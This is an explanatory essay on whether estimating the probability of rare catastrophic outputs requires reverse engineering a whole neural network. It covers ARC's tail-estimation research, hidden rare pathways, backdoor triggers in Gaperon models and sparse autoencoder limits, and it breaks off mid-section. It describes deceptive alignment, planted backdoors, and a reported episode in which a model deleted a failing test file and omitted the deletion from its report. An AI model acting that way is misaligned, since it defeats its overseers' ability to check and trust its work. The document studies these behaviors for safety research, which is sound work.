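# Does estimating the probability of rare outputs require modeling every mechanism in a neural network?

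## What is a tail probability, and what would it mean to model every mechanism?

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program does well on average over a set of examples. A network with excellent average performance can still produce, on one input in a billion, an output that would be unacceptable even once. The probability of such an output is called a tail probability, because statisticians call the thin far end of a distribution its tail. A small line of AI safety research, much of it from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tries to estimate tail probabilities by looking inside the network instead of waiting for failures to appear in tests.

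A very rare output might come from a part of the network that does nothing on ordinary inputs. An estimator that overlooks that part could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and it seems that the only way to be sure of overlooking nothing is to account for everything the network has learned to compute. That would mean fully reverse engineering the network, which is much more work than one might expect for a single number. Whether the estimate requires this depends a good deal on what exactly is being estimated and what counts as a "part".

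### The quantity

The standard statement of the problem, as in the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, needs a model M, which turns an input x into an output M(x), and a distribution D, which is a definite recipe for drawing inputs at random. It also needs a catastrophe detector C, a program that reads an output and answers 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The tail probability is then

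p = P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D.

The running example in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* is an AI engineering assistant. The input is a project description, the output is a suggested action, and C flags any action that would lead to large-scale harm. Laboratory versions are simpler. In Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), the "catastrophe" is a small language model picking one particular token (a word or fragment of a word) as its next output. C can also be a language model. For instance, to formalize "M writes buggy code", one could give M's output to a second model, ask whether the code contains bugs, and check whether the reply ends in yes.

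The probability p depends on both the model and the input distribution. The same network might have a p of 10⁻¹² on customer-service questions and a p near 1 on prompts from a skilled attacker. Also, p is the chance that C flags an output, which may differ from the chance of real harm. The Alignment Research Center admits that it does not yet know how to build a detector that reliably catches catastrophes and still lets a useful model pass. Its default idea is to have a weaker, trusted model examine the stronger model's proposals, but a strong enough model might get past that check. Building a reliable detector is a serious problem, but it is separate from computing p, which is very hard even with a flawless C.

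### Why anyone wants a number this small

Rare outputs matter partly because deployed models process billions of queries a day, while developers test them on only hundreds to thousands, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Suppose p is 10⁻⁹ and D describes the deployment accurately. A thousand test queries will almost certainly not produce the output. A billion real queries will produce it once on average, and the chance that it occurs at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ with n equal to a billion, or about 63%. That failure rate would be excellent for most faults, but it is too high for an output that must never occur.

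The other part is that inputs change. An output that is extremely rare on test inputs can become common once users look for "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The case that most interests ARC is more extreme. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that checks every input for evidence of the current year, behaves perfectly if it concludes the year is before 2032, and does something completely different otherwise. A model that behaves well in training and harmfully later, when it has the chance, is called "deceptively aligned". To trigger the switch, testers would have to forge documents from 2032, and a capable model may detect the forgery from a small inconsistency.

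A tail estimator makes the testers' job easier. Instead of finding a convincing document, they can write a distribution in which the president's name and the other doubtful details vary at random, so that a tiny share of the draws happens to look right, and then estimate p on that distribution. The estimate can be rough because, as the Alignment Research Center argues, a model that does harm deliberately under some conditions should have a far higher p than one that could only do it by accident. The weak point is the distribution, because p can be zero for a dangerous model if the distribution cannot produce the input that triggers the harm.

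### What sampling costs

The natural way to estimate p is to draw N inputs, run them all, and report the fraction of failures. On average this gives the right answer. The trouble is the spread around the average. Each run is a coin flip that comes up "failure" with probability p, so the standard deviation of the observed fraction is √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p, and dropping the 1 − p because p is tiny, gives

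relative error ≈ 1/√(Np).

If each run fails with probability p, one expects Np failures in N runs. Estimating p to within 10% takes about a hundred failures, which means about 10¹¹ runs if p is 10⁻⁹.

With a more ordinary budget of a million runs, the estimate will almost certainly be zero, because the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or about 0.999. Wu and Hilton note that such sampling cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. N runs without a failure do establish with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N, but for a million runs that bound is three in a million, three thousand times the actual value. To get reference values for their experiments, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through models of one to four layers. At a p of 10⁻⁹, even that many runs yield only about four hits on average, for a relative error near 50%.

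### Ways around the cost

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common, then reweights each result by how much more or less likely that input is under D. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this idea to the random outputs a model gives to a fixed query, sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. With this method, 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴, whereas 500 plain samples would include no such output about 95% of the time. The method still needs to sample some failures, and if no search can find one, it returns zero, just as plain sampling does.

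Activation extrapolation estimates the tail probability without searching for failures. It runs the network on a manageable number of ordinary inputs, records the internal activations or output scores, fits a distribution to them, and computes the tail probability from the fit. The simplest version records how far the target token's score falls below the highest score, fits a bell curve to these shortfalls, and computes how often a shortfall drawn from that curve would reach zero. The estimate depends on the tail having the shape that the bulk of the data suggests.

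A mechanistic estimate is one deduced from the structure of the network. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the toy example of a detector that outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold. If inspection shows that the conditions are independent, and each holds one time in a million, then the probability p of outputting 1 is 10⁻¹⁸. Plain sampling would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to find one such output, but measuring the conditions one at a time takes only about three million runs.

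The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". The working rule in its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanistic method for networks with random weights. It carries an approximate description of the activations from layer to layer without running any inputs, and its advantage over sampling grows as p shrinks. The question of modeling every mechanism arises for trained networks because they contain learned structure, meaning regularities that training put into the weights. Hilton says that a mechanistic algorithm for a trained model has to find and exploit all of that structure.

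### What counts as a mechanism

Philosophers of science use "mechanism" to mean a set of parts and activities whose organization produces some phenomenon. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) applies the term this way to neural networks. For tail probabilities, a mechanism (or pathway) is a part of a network's computation that produces a given output on some set of inputs.

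One of the cleanest known examples comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025), which trained small language models on Python code while forcing the great majority of the weights to be zero, leaving far fewer connections to trace. In Python, a piece of text can open with a single or a double quotation mark, but the closing mark has to match. In one of the models, two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One responds to both types of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one) uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal forward. The sign of that second signal determines which closing mark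 the model predicts.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The model still did the task when the researchers froze every node outside the circuit at its average value, but performance collapsed when they froze only the circuit's nodes.

Even here, it is hard to say where the mechanism ends. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and it uses nine of them to close quotation marks. The other 32 presumably matter for something else, and Gao and colleagues found that some of the nodes do not have a single meaning across the full range of training text. In ordinary networks, where most weights are not zero, the circuits for the same tasks are roughly sixteen times larger. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently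 to each.

Researchers also have no agreed rule for dividing up a network. Some take individual neurons as the units, while others take "features" (directions in the space of activations that seem to stand for a concept), circuits, or the geometry of whole populations of neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the choice as a hypothesis to test. Choosing circuits would not settle how to divide the network, since in the small-scale experiments of *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), several different circuits each reproduced a network's behavior with zero error. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes a method for splitting weights into mechanisms, with the proviso "if such mechanisms exist". Williams and colleagues reject the idea of a single true decomposition and argue that the right one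 depends on the purpose of the explanation.

There is no agreed list of a network's mechanisms. Take the model that misbehaves in 2032. Someone who divides the network into small parts will find a separate mechanism that tests for that year. Someone who uses larger parts could count the same computation as part of a general mechanism for reading dates and consider it covered, while missing the test that triggers the misbehavior. The worry about tail estimates is better stated as the concern that the estimator would have to account for everything the network has learned to compute, however one divides it into mechanisms.

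### Who has to understand it

People in the field use the word "account" for very different things. Much interpretability research aims for a human-readable account of some behaviors, and the quotation-mark circuit is one such account. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the interpretability team at Google DeepMind had stopped pursuing complete understanding in favor of work that it could check against concrete safety goals. An account of selected behaviors can be entirely correct and still give us no information about the tail, because researchers generally pick behaviors they already know about.

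Explaining everything in a network in terms humans can understand is a far more ambitious goal. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to reverse engineer a model's computations completely, but says that large parts of even OpenAI's small sparse models remain uninterpreted. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that full human understanding looks unattainable, because AI systems take on much of the detail of the world and no human can hold all of it. The reader allowed for a weaker version, in which a person need only be able to answer any particular question given plenty of time.

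The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a "full, algorithmic" understanding of neural networks, which it contrasts with the "partial, human" understanding that most of the field wants. This full understanding would be a formal object that an algorithm, not a person, uses to compute an estimate. The object may be as large as the network and just as unreadable.

The strength of the objection differs greatly across these. Anyone who hopes to estimate tail probabilities from a partial account should take it seriously, because the missing part may be exactly the pathway that produces the catastrophe. If people would have to understand the entire network, tail estimation becomes at least as hard as the most ambitious goal in interpretability, and many would reasonably give up on it. The objection partly describes what the Alignment Research Center (ARC) already plans to do. ARC expects to need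 a complete account, so the disagreement is about whether an algorithm can find one in an acceptable amount of computing time, which for ARC means roughly the time it took to train the network.

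## How does the argument run, step by step?

The argument that an accurate tail estimate requires a complete account of the network is spread across posts, talks and comments, and no single text sets it out in full. Most of these sources are by people who work or used to work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and several of those people are trying to make tail estimation succeed. Put in order, the parts give five premises, each followed in brackets by the question it depends on.

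1. The tail probability p is a sum of contributions p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, one for each mechanism that can produce the rare output. (Must an estimator count every pathway, or only those that carry most of the probability?)
2. Much of that sum comes from dedicated rare pathways, which are mechanisms that are active on very few inputs and have almost no effect on the rest. (Do rare outputs really come from pathways that are otherwise idle?)
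3. Nothing in the network's typical behavior reveals these pathways. (What have tail estimates on trained language models needed to know?)
4. An accurate estimator must therefore represent each of them. (Can the unexplained remainder be estimated without being understood?)
5. Representing all of them is full reverse engineering, meaning an account of everything the network has learned to compute. (Is covering everything a network has learned the same as reverse engineering it?)

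The argument is only about what an accurate estimate requires. None of its premises depends on whether complete reverse engineering would be enough to give the probability.

The claim that p is a sum is mostly bookkeeping, but it needs some care. If two mechanisms would each have produced the bad output on the same input, a plain sum counts that input twice and comes out too high. To avoid this, one can assign every failing input to exactly one mechanism, and treat two mechanisms that only produce the output together as a single joint one. Each contribution then has two factors:

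p_k = a_k × r_k,

where a_k is the share of inputs on which mechanism k is active, and r_k is the share of those inputs on which it yields the rare output. Two analysts who divide the network differently will get different lists of contributions, but both lists have to add up to the same p.

### One missing pathway

Consider a network with two pathways. Pathway A handles ordinary inputs and yields the bad output with probability 10⁻¹⁵. Pathway B wakes on one input in a million and then yields the bad output one time in a thousand. So

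p = (1 − 10⁻⁶) × 10⁻¹⁵ + 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁹,

and B contributes 99.9999% of it.

Suppose researchers have explained A perfectly and have never noticed B. Their account of the network is right on 999,999 inputs in a million, but their estimate of p is 10⁻¹⁵, which is too low by a factor of a million. If the network answers a billion queries a day, they will expect about one failure every 2,700 years, when the actual rate is about one a day.

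Conversely, someone who understood B, and knew nothing about A except that it almost never fails, would get p almost exactly right despite being ignorant of the network's behavior on nearly all inputs. So the share of a network's behavior that an account covers is a very poor guide to how accurate its tail estimate is.

In a million random runs, B has about a 63% chance of activating at least once, but only about a 0.1% chance of causing the bad output. A tester who looks only at outputs would probably see nothing wrong, even if B had been active. A tester who records the internal activations has a better chance of detecting B, because B activates a thousand times more often than it causes the bad output, and its activity might stand out in the recordings.

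The advantage disappears if B is active on only one input in a billion and then produces the bad output every time. The tail probability is still 10⁻⁹, but a million runs have only a 0.1% chance of activating B, so there is usually nothing to record. The harmful branch of the model that misbehaves in 2032 could be like this. However, the test of the year that leads to the branch runs on every input, and Hilton hopes that a method that examines the network's internals could find the branch and cut it off without triggering it.

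### Why a better fit to average behavior does not help

One might expect a careful enough fit to the network to pick up B anyway, since leaving B out makes the fit worse. It does make the fit worse, but only by a minute amount. The usual way to measure this is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which is the average extra surprise, in units called nats, that someone suffers by expecting one set of probabilities when events actually follow another. For an event with true probability p and believed probability q, it equals

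p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

With p = 10⁻⁹ and q = 10⁻¹⁵, the first term is 10⁻⁹ × ln(1,000,000), or about 1.38 × 10⁻⁸, and the second is about −0.1 × 10⁻⁸. The penalty for being wrong by a factor of a million is therefore about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ nats. It is this small because the formula takes the logarithm of that factor, about 13.8, and multiplies it by p.

Believing that a fair coin lands heads 51% of the time adds about 2 × 10⁻⁴ nats of loss, more than fifteen thousand times as much as missing B. A fitting procedure with limited capacity would therefore reduce its loss far more by correcting a small error about something common than by discovering B.

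The problem is slightly worse with real samples, because a million runs of the two-pathway network will almost certainly contain no failure. The false estimate that p is 10⁻¹⁵ then scores slightly better than the true value, since it assigns less probability to failure.

In 2024, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) pointed out this problem in one of its own methods, which starts from sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network trained to reconstruct another network's recorded activations as closely as possible by combining a few features from a large learned dictionary. If catastrophic inputs are rare, the recordings are unlikely to contain any, so the dictionary may lack the features needed to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. In the example above, if an autoencoder is trained on a hundred thousand random inputs, there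 is about a 90% chance that B is not active on any of them.

ARC's modified version does not need recorded catastrophes. It describes the activations in each layer as a weighted sum of features whose strengths vary independently, then chooses the next layer's features to keep a KL divergence small. It calculates a bound on that divergence with formulas instead of estimating it from samples, so it can in principle account for events that no sample would include.

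That deals with the missing data, but the method still minimizes an average. ARC gives the example of a "lethality" feature, which might help predict whether an AI system will behave catastrophically but be almost useless for modeling the system on typical inputs. Including such a feature would barely reduce the KL divergence, so the method may leave it out. ARC wants to replace KL divergence with a loss function (the quantity that fitting minimizes) that is more sensitive to whatever changes the probability of catastrophe. It had no precise definition of one and listed this among the major open questions for the approach. In 2026, Wu and colleagues still described more efficient training on losses dominated by rare events as a possible result of further work.

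It is easy enough to write down a penalty that takes a factor of a million seriously. To grade their estimators, Wu and Hilton used one based on the Itakura–Saito divergence,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. For the researchers who missed B, this comes to almost a million. An estimate that is too high by the same factor costs only about 12.8, so the penalty falls much more heavily on overlooking a dangerous pathway than on imagining one.

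Computing it requires the true p, or enough observed failures to estimate p. Wu and Hilton had good reference values because they had run small models billions of times. But the loss function ARC still lacks would have to guide the search for features in a network whose p nobody knows.

### From one pathway to all of them

An accurate estimator has to represent B in some way, but it doesn't have to find an input that activates B. Hilton imagines an algorithm that finds three neurons in the 2032 model, one that checks the president's name and two that check other details. If the algorithm can determine from the weights that the harmful output follows when all three fire together, it can estimate the probability that they will, even though nobody knows what input would cause this.

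The Alignment Research Center gives a larger example, in which a detector flags an action only if it is "too large" in 20 specific directions at once. Suppose that for each direction, the network has a feature that pushes the action that way and is active one time in a hundred. If the features are independent, the estimated probability of a flag is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

But the estimate can be far too low if it leaves out a route. Suppose the same network has a shortcut that triggers the detector whenever two features are active together, and each feature is active one time in a hundred. The shortcut contributes 10⁻⁴ to the probability, which makes the calculated 10⁻⁴⁰ negligible.

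The argument therefore extends from representing B to representing every dedicated rare pathway. The important pathway isn't known in advance, and a single omitted pathway can contribute more to the probability than all the ones the estimator has found. Hilton explains that this is also part of why ARC began with random weights, which contain no learned structure to find.

Estimating p may still not require modeling every mechanism. In the two-pathway network, dropping A changes p by about one part in a million, so an estimator can safely ignore some pathways if it can tell with little computation that they contribute little. The argument must also assume that no estimator can do this.

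### Too many routes to add up

David Matolcsi's version of the objection doesn't need a hidden pathway. Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025, left very skeptical of its agenda and explained why in a sequence of posts, beginning with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). ARC supported the project, and its *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends the posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

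Matolcsi considers prompting ChatGPT with ten words drawn independently and uniformly at random from an English dictionary. The task is to estimate the probability that the reply has at least a hundred words and ends with "I want to kill you". Matolcsi thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible, because there are so many different unlikely ways for ChatGPT to drift into a story that ends with those words.

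The difficulty here, unlike overlooking B, is that many routes could lead to the reply, and perhaps none matters much on its own. The reply might be a scene from a thriller, a song lyric, or an exercise in translating dialogue, all of which draw on abilities that ChatGPT uses constantly. Suppose a thousand routes contribute 10⁻¹³ each and a million others contribute 10⁻¹⁵ each. The larger routes add up to 10⁻¹⁰ and the smaller ones to 10⁻⁹, so someone who found only the larger routes would underestimate the total by a factor of 11.

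That error is much smaller than a factor of a million, but no single discovery would correct it. Matolcsi adds that if ChatGPT can search the web while it writes, the estimate also has to account for what it would find, and we can't learn that by analyzing the network alone. Matolcsi also worries about how an algorithm should divide limited explanatory effort among the parts of a network.

### From all the pathways to the whole network

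The step to full reverse engineering is the least rigorous in the argument. Listing every route to one bad output requires much less than explaining the whole network, since much of what a language model has learned may contribute nothing to that output. But it is hard to see how to show that a part of the network contributes nothing without examining it. If ruling a part out takes about as much work as explaining it, then making sure the list is complete means explaining the whole network.

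ARC now largely accepts that conclusion. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had recently returned to ARC wrote that in a purely computational system "we explain everything". The comment describes a single explanation that would help answer typical questions about the network. It would leave out unimportant details with no structure behind them, which the estimator would handle by using more computing time. So "everything" here means everything the network has learned, which is less than every fact about what it does.

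Gabriel Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, presents such estimates as an alternative to reverse engineering a network's circuits, since no human has to understand the result. That makes the conclusion less daunting but doesn't make the explanation easy to find. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director gives less than a 50% chance that explaining a network's behavior is not much harder than finding that behavior by training.

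### What one wants from the estimate

The strength of the argument depends on what the estimator is for, and there are at least three possible goals.

The most demanding goal is a point estimate, a number close to p, for example within a factor of ten. Both versions of the objection apply here. Researchers who overlook B are off by a factor of a million, and those who stop after Matolcsi's larger routes narrowly miss the target. ARC itself thinks accurate tail estimates are probably infeasible in general because of computational complexity.

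An upper bound guarantees that p is no larger than some number. It must cover the whole network, but it can require much less understanding. Suppose we can prove that B is active on at most one input in a million, but know nothing else about it. Even if B fails whenever it is active, it contributes at most 10⁻⁶ to p, so p is at most about 10⁻⁶, whatever B computes.

The bound is also a thousand times higher than the true value, and about three million runs without a failure would give a similar one at 95% confidence. A much tighter bound requires some knowledge of what B does when it is active. ARC's methods are mostly meant to give best guesses rather than bounds, and Wu acknowledges that they often have no provable limit on their error.

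The third goal, which matters most to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Suppose the dangerous model contains both A and B and has a tail probability of 10⁻⁹, while the safe one contains only A and has a tail probability of 10⁻¹⁵. With a threshold of 10⁻¹², halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, the estimator can be wrong by a factor of several hundred in either direction and still classify both models correctly. ARC argues that one wouldn't even need an estimate for the safe model, as long as one noticed that the dangerous one might deliberately cause a catastrophe under some conditions.

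This makes Matolcsi's example much weaker. An error of a factor of 11 is harmless here, and a violent last line in a story does not distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Wu and Hilton say that the definition of catastrophe would have to be so demanding that a model could not trigger it by accident. Most of the innocent routes would then drop out of the sum.

Omitting B is still just as damaging, though, because the estimator then returns 10⁻¹⁵ for both models. The error would also affect training. In its 2026 plan, the Alignment Research Center proposes to train a model until its estimated probability of catastrophe is acceptably small. If the estimate leaves out B, lowering it does not require changing B, and the developers would see a reassuringly low estimate for a model that is as dangerous as before.

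## Do rare outputs really come from pathways that are otherwise idle?

The difficulty in the two-pathway example came from B, a pathway that does nothing on almost every input. But B was hypothetical, and a network can produce a rare output without such a pathway. Its main mechanism may be very slightly inaccurate, so that it gives the wrong answer on the few inputs that fall on the border between two answers. Or several fairly common features may all be active on the same input. In both cases the parts responsible are active on ordinary inputs too, so one can learn about the rare output by studying those inputs. The premise holds only for outputs that come from dedicated pathways that are otherwise idle, so how widely it applies depends on how common those pathways are.

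### Near misses of the main mechanism

The clearest example of a near miss comes from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks that ARC offers as test cases for interpretability. One of them has ten weights. It receives two numbers, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and must pick the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. It gets this wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

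The network has two internal neurons, each of which outputs zero whenever its input is negative. Call the two numbers x₀ and x₁, and let Δ be the network's score for "the second number is smaller" minus its score for "the first number is smaller". If we plot each pair of numbers as a point on a plane, rays from the origin cut the plane into six wedges, and within each wedge

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and differ from wedge to wedge. The network is right when Δ is positive for x₀ > x₁ and negative for x₀ < x₁.

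Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the diagonal x₀ = x₁. The network is right everywhere in these wedges if the appropriate coefficient is the larger one, which it always is. The diagonal runs through the other two wedges, where the network is right everywhere only if a₀ and a₁ are exactly equal. Training made them equal to within about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

That small mismatch accounts for all the errors. The network switches its answer along the line a₀x₀ = a₁x₁, whose slope differs from the diagonal's by about 1/2,048. For lines this close to the diagonal, the angle between them is half the difference in slope, or about 1/4,096 of a radian. There is one such sliver at each end of the diagonal, so together they take up about 1/2,048 of a radian. Since the pair of numbers is equally likely to point in any direction, and a full circle is 2π radians,

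error rate ≈ 1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to reach similar precision.

No part of this network is idle. The errors all happen on pairs of nearly equal numbers, and the network handles those pairs with the same neurons and coefficients it uses for the rest of the wedge. ARC also handwrote a version that never makes a mistake, with every weight at +1 or −1. In that version, one neuron ends up holding how much the first number exceeds the second, and the other holds how much the second exceeds the first. The trained network makes its rare errors because it differs slightly from this version.

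But an explanation of the ordinary behavior explains the tail only if it is numerically precise. Someone who said that the network subtracts one number from the other and checks the sign would be right about 12,999 inputs out of 13,000, but would predict an error rate of zero. ARC scores an explanation partly by counting, in bits, the surprising facts about the weights that had to be checked. The total here is about 40 bits, and 22 of them go to checking that the coefficients in the two diagonal wedges are nearly equal, which is the precision that determines the tail.

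But the work doesn't grow as the errors become rarer. If the coefficients agreed to one part in 2³⁰, the network would err about once in 6.7 billion tries, and we could get that rate from the weights just as easily. Sampling would need hundreds of billions of runs to measure it to within 10%. The example shows that an output can be rare without having a rare cause, though it is tiny, and ARC has not managed anything comparable for a related network with 432 weights.

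### Coincidences of ordinary features

The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a detector whose rare output requires three independent one-in-a-million conditions to coincide. The output has probability 10⁻¹⁸, but each condition is a trillion times more common, so the conditions can be studied separately.

The three million runs that ARC quotes are a bare minimum. In a million runs, a given condition occurs once on average and has about a 37% chance of not occurring at all. Measuring each condition's probability to within 10% would take about a hundred million runs per condition, and the product would then be accurate to within about 17%. Estimating the output's probability that accurately by direct sampling would take more than 10¹⁹ runs.

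The Alignment Research Center's 20-direction example, in which each feature is active one time in a hundred, has a far smaller probability, 10⁻⁴⁰, but is easier to estimate. A hundred thousand runs would show each feature about a thousand times, enough to estimate its frequency to within about 3% and the product of all 20 frequencies to within about 14%. The difficulty of estimating an output of this kind depends on how rare its rarest feature is, however rare the output itself is.

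All of this assumes that the features are independent. If something makes all 20 active together on one input in a billion, the tail probability is at least 10⁻⁹, and the estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ is far too low. The common cause may be in the input data or in the network.

ARC gives a small example of the second possibility. Suppose one layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, whose answer is "yes" half the time and looks random. The next layer computes the same function again and outputs 1 if the two answers match, which they always do. An estimator that works through the network one layer at a time and can't analyze the complicated function will treat the answers as two independent coin flips and estimate a 50% chance of a match. With 20 different functions, each computed twice, it would estimate about a one-in-a-million chance that every pair matches, even though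 every pair always does.

This is a serious mistake, and it happens because the estimator leaves out a connection between two computations that both run on every input, not because it leaves out an idle pathway. More careful study of the network's ordinary behavior could reveal the connection.

A coincidence differs from a dedicated rare pathway in what happens after the features become active together. In the 20-direction example, nothing inside the model activates only when all 20 features are active. The action comes out large in every direction, and the detector flags it. In Hilton's 2032 model, the three neurons feed into a branch that does nothing until all of them fire. One would have to know both how often that happens and what the branch then does, but ordinary inputs never activate the branch, so they don't show what it does.

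### Planted triggers

Backdoors are the most direct evidence that such branches can exist. A backdoor is a behavior that someone plants in a model through its training data and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The developers of Gaperon, a family of French and English language models, planted a harmless one for research. The model switches from English to French after a certain three-word Latin phrase.

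In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced this switch through the version with 8 billion weights. They ran the model once with the phrase and once with noise in its place. Then they copied the activations of one component at a time from the first run into the second, to measure how much of the French output each one restored. Attention heads in the early layers assemble the phrase, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then travels through the middle layers to the last layer, where a single block turns it into French and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

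Someone looking for French in the middle layers would have missed the signal. Kulumba and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize French from the model's activations. The classifiers identified ordinary French text at every layer, but they rated the triggered text as English through much of the middle and later part of the network. The signal was still there, since corrupting it at any layer stopped the switch.

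When the researchers scrambled the fragments of the phrase, none of the 128 heads they examined in the early layers had any noticeable effect. The model's output leaned toward French on about 98% of prompts with the real phrase, compared with 12% of prompts with the scrambled one. This is close to the premise that a pathway is almost idle until its trigger phrase appears.

The route overlaps with the rest of the model, though. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon models of three sizes. For each, they identified the ten attention heads that matter most for the trigger and the ten that matter most for the output language in ordinary text. Between three and six heads were on both lists. The Jaccard index, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two lists, was between 0.18 and 0.43, compared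 with less than 0.01 expected by chance.

Kulumba and colleagues likewise found that the last layer processes the triggered signal and ordinary French in the same way, and that corrupting the signal could make the model's text incoherent. A second trigger, for German, gave results too noisy to analyze, probably because the model had seen very little German. The trigger seems to depend on a skill the model already has.

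So the part that recognizes the phrase is specific to the trigger, but much of the machinery that produces the French is not. In the product a × r, someone who understood perfectly how the model produces French would know a lot about r, which describes what happens once the switch has occurred. They could not estimate a, because they would not know that three words of Latin could cause the switch.

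These results come from one family of models and harmless triggers, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that they may. Triggers that differ completely in form might all act through one shared mechanism that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. A defender could then plant their own backdoor and use it to interfere with an unknown one. If this is right, an estimator might need to model only a few harmful mechanisms, but it would still have to find the many triggers that can activate them.

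### Memorized text and rare facts

Training also produces narrowly used parts without anyone planting them. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the parts of a language model that reproduce memorized text. They split some of the weights of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, into components and ranked them by curvature, which is roughly how sharply disturbing a component raises the model's average loss. A component that helps reproduce one passage can matter a great deal for that passage and hardly at all for anything else, so it ranks near the bottom. Averaging over all inputs obscures its effect, just as KL divergence obscured the effect of pathway B.

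Removing low-ranked components from three layers cut exact recitation of memorized passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. The model's scores on logical reasoning tests were 95–106% of their original level, compared with 74–86% on questions that require recalling facts without a source and 66–74% on math with a lot of arithmetic.

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It fell by 78% for naming a company's chief executive, the rarest kind of fact in the test, but changed by only a few points for the most common kinds, such as naming a country's largest city. The ranking by rarity is approximate, because the researchers took it from an earlier model trained on different data. Still, this is good evidence for the premise, and it comes from ordinary training.

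But narrowly used components can still be active on ordinary text. In one layer that the researchers describe, the lower half of the ranking responded only about 23% more strongly to memorized text than to other text. Removing the low-ranked components also made the model somewhat worse at predicting text in general, and arithmetic is a common skill. Many rare facts seem to share the same components, with each fact using its own combination. An analyst would find these components active on ordinary inputs, but could not easily tell from that activity which passages the model could recite.

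### Why small dictionaries miss rare features

Rare features have so little effect on the average that the tools for finding features miss them. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) explains why with a simple model. Each feature is either present or absent, and the autoencoder's dictionary has a limited number of slots. Whenever a feature occurs, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no slot and a smaller amount, λ, if it has one. Giving a slot to a feature that occurs with frequency p therefore reduces the expected loss by p(1 − λ). The loss is lowest when the slots go to the most frequent features, so a larger dictionary adds the next most frequent ones.

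The list may be very long. Suppose the most common feature occurs on one input in ten and frequency is inversely proportional to rank, so the hundredth feature is a hundred times rarer than the first. A feature that occurs once in a billion inputs would then be number 100 million, while a dictionary with two million slots would stop at features that occur about once in 20 million inputs. If frequency fell faster, the rare feature would come earlier on the list, but still after every more common feature.

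Even with enough slots, rare features are slow to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) points out that the training signal for a feature, averaged over inputs, is proportional to how often the feature is active. The paper proposes a training method that divides this factor out, which should help with features that occur at least occasionally in the training data. *Position* (2025) reports that how reproducibly an autoencoder learns a feature is also linked to the feature's frequency, and that the link is stronger in larger dictionaries.

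This has already affected a safety investigation. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes an episode in which the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention the deletion in its report. A tool that translates activations into words produced descriptions about grading on roughly a tenth of the tokens. But Anthropic's sparse autoencoders showed no feature for awareness of a grader, and Anthropic suspects they may not have been large enough to learn one.

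### Misbehavior that runs through common features

In the same episode, however, the sparse autoencoders showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules, which became active as the model deleted the file. There is now quite a lot of similar evidence that models can misbehave using features they also use for other things.

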